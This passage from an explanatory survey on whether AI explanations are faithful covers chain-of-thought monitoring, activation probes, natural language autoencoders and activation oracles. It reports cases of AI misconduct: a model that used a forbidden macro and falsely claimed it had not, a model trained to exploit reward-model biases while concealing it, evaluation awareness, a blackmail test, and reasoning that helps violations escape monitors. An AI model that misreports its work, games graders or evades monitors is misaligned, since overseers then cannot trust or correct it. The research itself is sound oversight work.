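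The fluent rewriting was much less useful for prediction than the stiff template that quoted a whole sentence, so an evaluator who judged explanations by how natural they sounded would have chosen the less useful one. Single words did not help, probably because they gave the observer too little context.

Chains of thought helped most in this study, whereas in the earlier experiment with yes/no questions they had no clear advantage over reasons written after the answer. The tasks may account for the difference, since a chain of thought about a passage can include facts that also bear on the next question. In one case, the chain included the fact that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

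That remark would help to predict any competent model, and Hong and Roth found that most of the benefit carried over to other models. Chains of thought from Meta's Llama model raised exact predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. This agrees with what Mayne and colleagues found when they swapped explanations. An explanation's predictive value seems to come mostly from information about the problem, and less from information specific to the model that wrote it.

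### Prediction without an explanation

An overseer who only needs to predict a model's behaviour may not need an explanation in words. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the models' reasoning whether they would refuse or comply. One model wrote in its chain of thought that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

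The researchers compared text-reading monitors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, compressed them to 50 numbers, and trained the probe to predict whether a case ended in a refusal. The table gives the results for one model as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed refusals and false predictions of refusal.

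| Set of harmful requests | Probe on activations | Best method that read the text | Random guessing at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

In a smaller test with 100 training examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of computer science graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could also predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later.

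The text monitors here did far worse than METR's detector. One possible reason, based on the necessity argument, is that a model can decide whether to refuse without a long calculation, so the deciding factor need not appear in the text. METR's detector could also compare the chain of thought with what solving a hard problem looks like, whereas someone reading a model's reasoning about a harmful request has no such standard.

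Although the probe did better on average, on a second measure a text classifier narrowly beat it for one of the five models and beat it by a wider margin for another. Chan and colleagues tested only one kind of behaviour, and only in open models that had no further safety training after learning to reason. They also note that the link between activations and answers may not be causal.

A probe gives an overseer a number but no reason. That number is the extreme case of an account that predicts behaviour without explaining it, like the bare verdict in the code-review example. The overseer can use it to stop a harmful answer, but she can't learn from it what the model relied on or whether the same signal will work on a different kind of request.

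### Monitorability in late 2026

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for by reading a model's reasoning text. Some researchers use the term more broadly to include monitoring a model's actions and activations. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can leave out many influences on an answer and still reveal the one that matters. Monitorability also depends on the behaviour, so a model may be easy to monitor for sabotage that takes planning but hard to monitor for bias.

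Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might not last, because newer designs could let models do more reasoning in their activations and heavier training could make their written reasoning less readable. But in March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control how they wrote their reasoning, and argued that this made monitoring more reliable.

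By September, OpenAI had reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the model's system card as describing "a substantial decrease". According to the passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary published that month, this means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both under ordinary conditions and when it had an incentive to evade monitors. The company still uses monitoring and said it had extended the practice to all of Astra's tool use outside the company.

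In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models became better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their initial training made them better at predicting text, and when their design changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over their chains of thought. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

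OpenAI acknowledges that the two measures are imperfect. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also described earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, a tradeoff developers may have to accept.

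Reasoning text can make a monitor worse at detecting violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have contained convincing excuses, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records compared. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots.

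Exame also reports tests in which reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. The chain of thought can also show that a model suspects it is being evaluated, which its actions rarely would. In one test, six OpenAI models expressed this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. But Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

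The most recent assessment is the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. METR got its near-perfect results from models released in 2025, using clues that those models could not work out without writing down their reasoning. A newer model may not need to write anything down to work out the same clues, so researchers would have to measure the clues' difficulty again before expecting the same results.

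## Are AI-written accounts of a model's internals more faithful?

AI-written accounts of a model's internals can reveal influences that the model's stated reasons leave out, and in that respect they can be more faithful. But they also contain many false claims, and researchers cannot directly check the claims that matter most, which are about the model's reasoning.

### Descriptions of single neurons

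Early AI-written accounts described a network one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number for each piece of text the model reads. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to write a short description of what made a neuron active, and scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues later found that descriptions with high scores still contained errors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers in a review of research on the faithfulness of explanations in words.

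Suppose a neuron is active on 50 words out of 1,000, and an observer using its description predicts activity on 60 words, 45 of them correctly. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is high, about 0.81. But the neuron is inactive on a quarter of the predicted words, and the score doesn't measure what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

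Researchers have since moved on to describing whole activations. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced Anthropic's method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It uses three copies of the same language model, and works as follows:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one position in the text, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
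2. The activation verbalizer receives the activation, but not the text, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. The researchers reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and train the reconstructor to make smaller errors.

Let h be the original activation, z the description, and AR(z) the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The quantity to minimise is the reconstruction loss:

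loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many texts. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

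Untrained copies of a model write nonsense when they receive an activation, so the researchers began with a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning on the reconstruction loss raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

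### What the training rewards

The training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE rose.

The finished verbalizers write readable English, but that English could still contain a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

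A bigger problem is that the descriptions can be false. If a verbalizer writes "a king of France" whenever a text is about a king of Spain, the reconstructor can learn to translate this back, and the loss stays low. Šekrst and Geld compare this gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately to the gap between people's reports of their own thinking and what drives their behaviour.

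Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were better than his verbalizer at classifying the same activations.

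The most direct test comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, the researchers told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each verbalizer's claims were true of the text.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
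|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although hardly any of its claims were true. Further training improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate.

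One possible reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers those last words, reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims followed a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode.

Reinforcement learning removed irrelevant claims. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the activation does help the reconstructor, and training does not remove it for being false.

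### How often the descriptions are wrong

To measure how often its NLAs make false claims, Anthropic ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat through training, even as reconstruction improved.

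General claims were more reliable than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures, in which 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

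The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the small Qwen NLA (0.61 against 0.70), but its claims were true far more often. The two studies used different judges and texts, so this comparison is rough, but it is another reason not to treat reconstruction accuracy as a measure of truth.

Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this signal is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other means.

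These rates all cover claims about the text, which an overseer can read for herself. She needs the descriptions for their claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody has measured how often those are true. For example, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for running a series of commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The verbalizer's descriptions described this as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model wrote nothing about misleading anyone. That explanation fits the behaviour well, but the text can't confirm it. It is also hard to say whether the explanation counts as a theme or a detail.

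### Checking descriptions by other means

Anthropic tested some claims about a model's reasoning indirectly. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break suggested that it had already planned this rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had previously found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku using other methods.

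To test whether the plan affected the output, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

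This is evidence that the description picked out something in the activation that affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan, since adding the idea of a mouse might make the word more likely anyway. To address this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't mention the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) rewarded even ones. The model gave even numbers and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

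Experiments like these matter because an activation can contain information that the model never uses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and does not require it to describe the computation that follows. This standard is narrower than faithfulness to the process that produced the output. A description could meet it by correctly reporting that the activation encodes a patient's age, even if age made no difference to the diagnosis.

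In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, the method that had shown how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

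The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone. That conclusion seems reasonable, but the attribution graph supports only the claim about which number the model used.

The strongest confirmation of the descriptions came from outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model answered in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions kept mentioning that language before the reply and hardly mentioned other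 foreign languages.

The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The descriptions had led to a discovery that people could verify without relying on them. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained real information about the model, though not every sentence in them is necessarily true.

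### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports signs of it in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations with users.

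The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, rose when they added activations associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted those activations.

These results are encouraging but have other possible explanations. A more realistic prompt contains fewer signs of a test, so a verbalizer that merely reported features of the text would give the same result. Adding an activation associated with tests may also lead the verbalizer to mention tests, whatever the model would otherwise have believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure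 showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from a much longer response.

### The auditing benchmark

Descriptions with some false details might still be useful to an overseer if they help her find out what is wrong with a model. Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had deliberately given a hidden motive. The model's training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the automated judges that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

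The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed more than four times out of five. The NLA improved the auditor's chance of connecting odd habits to their cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. Results also depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. When the auditor could search the model's initial training text, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

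The test also can't show where the information in the verbalizer's description came from. Anthropic built the verbalizer from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had already learned about the fictional study. It might have decoded "known reward model biases" from the activation, or the activation might have triggered what it learned about the study in training. Either would help this auditor, because the verbalizer and the target had learned the same things, but the description would be faithful to the activation only in the first case.

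### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Li and colleagues studied this problem in two older kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without special training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers asked whether these methods revealed privileged information, which an observer can get from a model's internals but not by prompting it.

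The researchers first used a benchmark from earlier research, with questions about facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers for two open models.

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, reading activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, reading activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
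| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalizers did no better on average than a model that never saw the activations, so high scores on this benchmark are not evidence of insight into the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score well on their training evaluations, and they use those evaluations only to compare NLAs.

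Li and colleagues also trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. A verbalizer could get these facts only from the target's activations. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored zero, although the target had learned the facts. In another version, the researchers took facts that fitted each name's apparent background and shuffled them among the people. The verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, apparently because the verbalizers were relying on their own associations with the names.

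In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the invented facts to the verbalizer rather than the target. A faithful verbalizer should not have reported them, but LIT gave them in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got credit if any of its many outputs was right, but the higher scores are harder to attribute to guessing.

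These experiments used models with about eight billion weights and didn't test NLAs, but they expose a weakness in any method that uses a capable language model to describe another. A verbalizer with more knowledge is better at filling gaps with sensible guesses, and a reader can't easily tell these guesses from information that came from the activation.

A related concern is text inversion, in which a verbalizer recovers the text the model was reading and answers from that. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from activations, and a language model that saw only the reconstruction often answered about as well as the verbalizers. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tested a model that had learned only to recover the source text. It first scored 0.411, against 0.516 for the better of two verbalizers trained on questions, but overtook both after further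 training. Text inversion is of little use to overseers, because they already have the text.

### Evidence that NLAs read more than the text

Researchers have tried to rule out text inversion by training a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then testing whether the word appears in a verbalizer's descriptions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models, using verbalizers trained on the original models before those models learned any secret. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions.

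A verbalizer could still guess "moon" from written hints about the night sky. But Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions named the word most often at the very start of the model's turn, before it had written any hints in that reply, which makes guessing from the text less likely. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied a verbalizer to the difference between the secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of their models.

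In a November 2026 paper, Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passages of text and asked for the writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for this purpose.

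### More training doesn't always help

Reconstruction accuracy and usefulness can also diverge during training. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their evaluations improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept improving, but scores for identifying a text's historical period and for revealing mathematical reasoning fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer may replace information an auditor wants with information that helps more with reconstruction.

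In the mathematics test, Qwen had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to take place in its activations. A judge decided whether the description mentioned a plausible method for solving the problem. This measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the judge knew the problem and the answer but not which method Qwen had used. An earlier test on three open models, in June 2026, found occasional hints of hidden reasoning but rarely a coherent chain of steps. It could not rule out that the verbalizers had guessed the problem and the answer and invented the steps between them.

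In another evaluation, the task was to judge whether a planted hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers established the true cause by removing the hint and asking the model again. The NLA's score did not improve after the first 100 steps or with a better design. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

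*Would this change your answer?* tested whether several methods, including NLAs, helped to predict when an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than a baseline that saw only the transcript, so descriptions of the model's internals did not improve predictions, at least of this kind.

### Correcting false claims

Since the training doesn't reward truth, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for it. One proposal is to check whether the names and numbers in a description appear in the source text. Bazzani and Mossing used a broader check, in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and several possible continuations. The check rewarded true claims and penalised false ones.

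When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For one list of musical genres, the normal verbalizer described an independent music blog in Washington DC, a location that the quoted text didn't mention. The verbalizer with the extra reward described a "music listing involving release or artist context", which tells the reader little. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps worked better. It substantially increased accuracy and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer, though the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

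The remedy covers only claims that a judge can check against text. The judge's instructions were to ignore claims about the model's inner state. Those claims might become more accurate as claims about the text do, but the experiment didn't test this. Readers who find that all the checkable claims are true may also trust the uncheckable ones more than they should.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" An auditor can therefore ask about what interests her, whereas an NLA describes whatever helps to reconstruct the activation.

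The drawback is that a question suggests an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model believes that a user is Russian, the oracle can make a reasonable guess from the question. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. When the researchers asked why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

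In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list made-up answers, vagueness and text inversion among the main problems with current oracles. They made four improvements to the training, including a better set of example conversations and activations from more layers. The oracles became much more pleasant to use, but only marginally more capable.

### When AI explains and AI grades

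Many of the results above rely on one language model to judge another's work. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start guesses, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims were true, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. The verbalizer and reconstructor were copies of the Claude model under study. Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen for the NLA, but Claude models wrote its warm-start descriptions and did most of the grading.

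Checking AI-written descriptions with a grader is circular if the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the explainer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 descriptions are false. A grader that misses 10% of errors of every kind passes 20 of them. If it instead makes the same mistake that produced half of the false descriptions, it passes all 100 of those and 10 of the rest, so 110 false descriptions would appear to be confirmed.

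The warm start is one place where a shared misconception could enter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt deliberately leads Claude to imagine what a language model is thinking, which inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chatbot conversations, but did not study the problem carefully. If Claude tends to attribute human-like motives to models, the verbalizer could learn that habit from Claude's guesses, and a Claude grader could find the resulting descriptions sensible.

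The risk is smaller when a grader can compare a claim with the text, because the text limits how far a shared assumption can mislead it. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand for signs of evaluation awareness, and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. The team adjusted the audit grader until it matched their judgement on 22 reports. These checks show that the graders read descriptions as people do, but not that the descriptions are true.

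Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's account is therefore more persuasive. The faulty training data, the secret words and the rigged tool's wrong answer all existed whether or not any model had described them correctly. Attribution graphs are less independent than they seem, because a person or a model must first interpret the features that make them up. A claim that a model was trying to avoid detection can't be checked against any such independent record, and a second model's agreement can't replace one.

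## When does a predictive but unfaithful explanation fail?

An explanation that misdescribes a model's computation can predict the model's behaviour only while the stated reason is correlated with the real one. New kinds of input or a change to the system can break that correlation. The explanation may also have been wrong all along about rare cases that barely affect its average score.

### A new batch of patches

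The code reviewer from the earlier example bases its decisions only on whether an account is marked "trusted", yet the false explanation "it approves patches that pass the tests" matched 980 of the reviewer's last 1,000 decisions.

Suppose the company now has AI agents write patches and gives all of them trusted accounts. Of their first 1,000 patches, 400 fail the tests.

| | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed the tests |
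|---|---|---|
| Number in the new batch | 600 | 400 |
| Verdict the false explanation predicts | Approve | Reject |
| Model's actual verdict | Approve | Approve |

The explanation is right about 600 patches and wrong about 400. All 400 are failing patches, which an overseer who believes the explanation would expect the model to reject. In the old record, half of the 20 errors were good patches that the model rejected, which wastes time but does little harm.

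The overseer has no warning of this. The share of patches that pass the tests has risen from 50% in the old record to 60% in the new batch, so if she watches the test results, as the false explanation gives her reason to, the new batch looks slightly better than usual.

Once the bad patches cause trouble, she would probably tighten the tests. Suppose that 700 of the same 1,000 patches fail the stricter tests. She now expects 300 approvals, but the model approves all 1,000 again, so the explanation predicts only 300 of its decisions correctly. She has spent effort on a safeguard that has no effect, and she probably feels safer because of it.

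The true explanation would have led her to the account marks. If she removed the mark from the AI agents' accounts, the model would reject all 1,000 patches, including the 600 that passed the original tests, and she would know she needed a different reviewer.

### New kinds of input

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, recommends testing explanations on inputs that keep the supposed mechanism intact but break competing shortcuts. For the code reviewer, one such input would be a failing patch from a trusted account.

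Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained the models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The task was to predict each closing bracket, which has to match the most recent bracket still open. They then simplified part of each model's computation, as people often do to make a network easier to interpret, and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original.

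One simplified version of a model kept only four dimensions of the activations that determine which earlier brackets the model draws on. On familiar bracket patterns, it made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar patterns.

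Another simplification made the model draw on a single earlier bracket at a time. It matched the original well on unfamiliar patterns, but did slightly better when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting, and could not have predicted this error or its direction from the good agreement on familiar inputs.

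Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger where a model had to use one particular feature precisely, and smaller where several nearby clues pointed to the same answer. Their stand-ins for the models were simplified networks, not explanations in words, but like the explanation of the code reviewer, they failed because researchers had checked them only where their differences from the original models didn't show.

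### Changes to the system

People often use explanations to decide what to change. Feature attribution methods score each input feature by its contribution to the model's output. A positive score for a loan applicant's income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would improve her chances, though people may read it that way.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their result covers methods with two properties, which include the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

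- Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs.
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own effect.

Suppose two loan models use only income. Both give an applicant who earns £40,000 a 0.7 probability of approval, and both average 0.5 over the comparison applicants. By completeness, the score for income must be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in each model. But near £40,000, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. The score depends only on the output at £40,000 and the average, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help. Linearity extends this argument to models with many features.

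The general theorem concerns a user who looks at the scores and decides whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let specificity be the lowest chance, across all the rising models, that she correctly answers "rises". Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, across all the falling models, that she correctly answers "falls". Then, whatever rule she uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss recognises half of falling models and half of rising ones. If the user's rule recognises at least 90% of falling models, she can't be sure that it will recognise more than 10% of rising ones. The theorem requires the range of possible models to be fairly rich, as it is for neural networks. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

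This guarantee covers all possible models, and explanations might work better on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at inputs very close to the original, such as LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

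The loan example shows that correct scores, which accurately summarize a model's outputs, can still reveal little about the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs instead. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether any of ten features affects the model's output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. An overseer who can run these tests doesn't need an explanation to predict the effect of a change, but she does need one when there are too many possible changes to try.

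### Rare cases and averages

The problem was already present in the code reviewer's old record, which included ten failing patches that the model had approved. An overseer would most want to stop patches like these, but they made up only 1% of the record.

Average-case assurance is evidence about how often an explanation is wrong over an expected mix of inputs, while worst-case assurance is evidence about how wrong it can be on any input within a stated range. NSG gives only average-case assurance, which may be enough when each error does little harm. For example, if a bad patch takes an hour to revert, ten bad patches take ten hours to revert. But if one bad patch could give an attacker control of the company's servers, a low average error rate gives little assurance.

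Random testing is a slow way to find rare errors. If an explanation is wrong about one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the error. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 tests, or about three million if the explanation is wrong about one input in a million. These figures assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, and a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

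Researchers can instead look for failures deliberately. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for three published circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly perform a task on their own. Earlier researchers had mostly checked that a circuit matched the full model on average, but this study searched for the inputs on which each circuit differed most from it. Two of the three behaved differently from the full model even on harmless inputs from the tasks they were supposed to explain.

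A deliberate search gives better evidence than an average, but it can still miss things. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems to look for weaknesses in the model's behaviour. But he would also invest in studying models' internals, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

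### Many explanations for one network

Studying a network's internals may not yield a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation. One task was to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either check succeeded.

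The researchers tried the two main strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that performs the task on its own and then work out what each unit in it computes. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

The second strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that match its variables, using the swap tests described earlier. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every test. Both algorithms had such matches, so the swap tests could not show which one the network was using.

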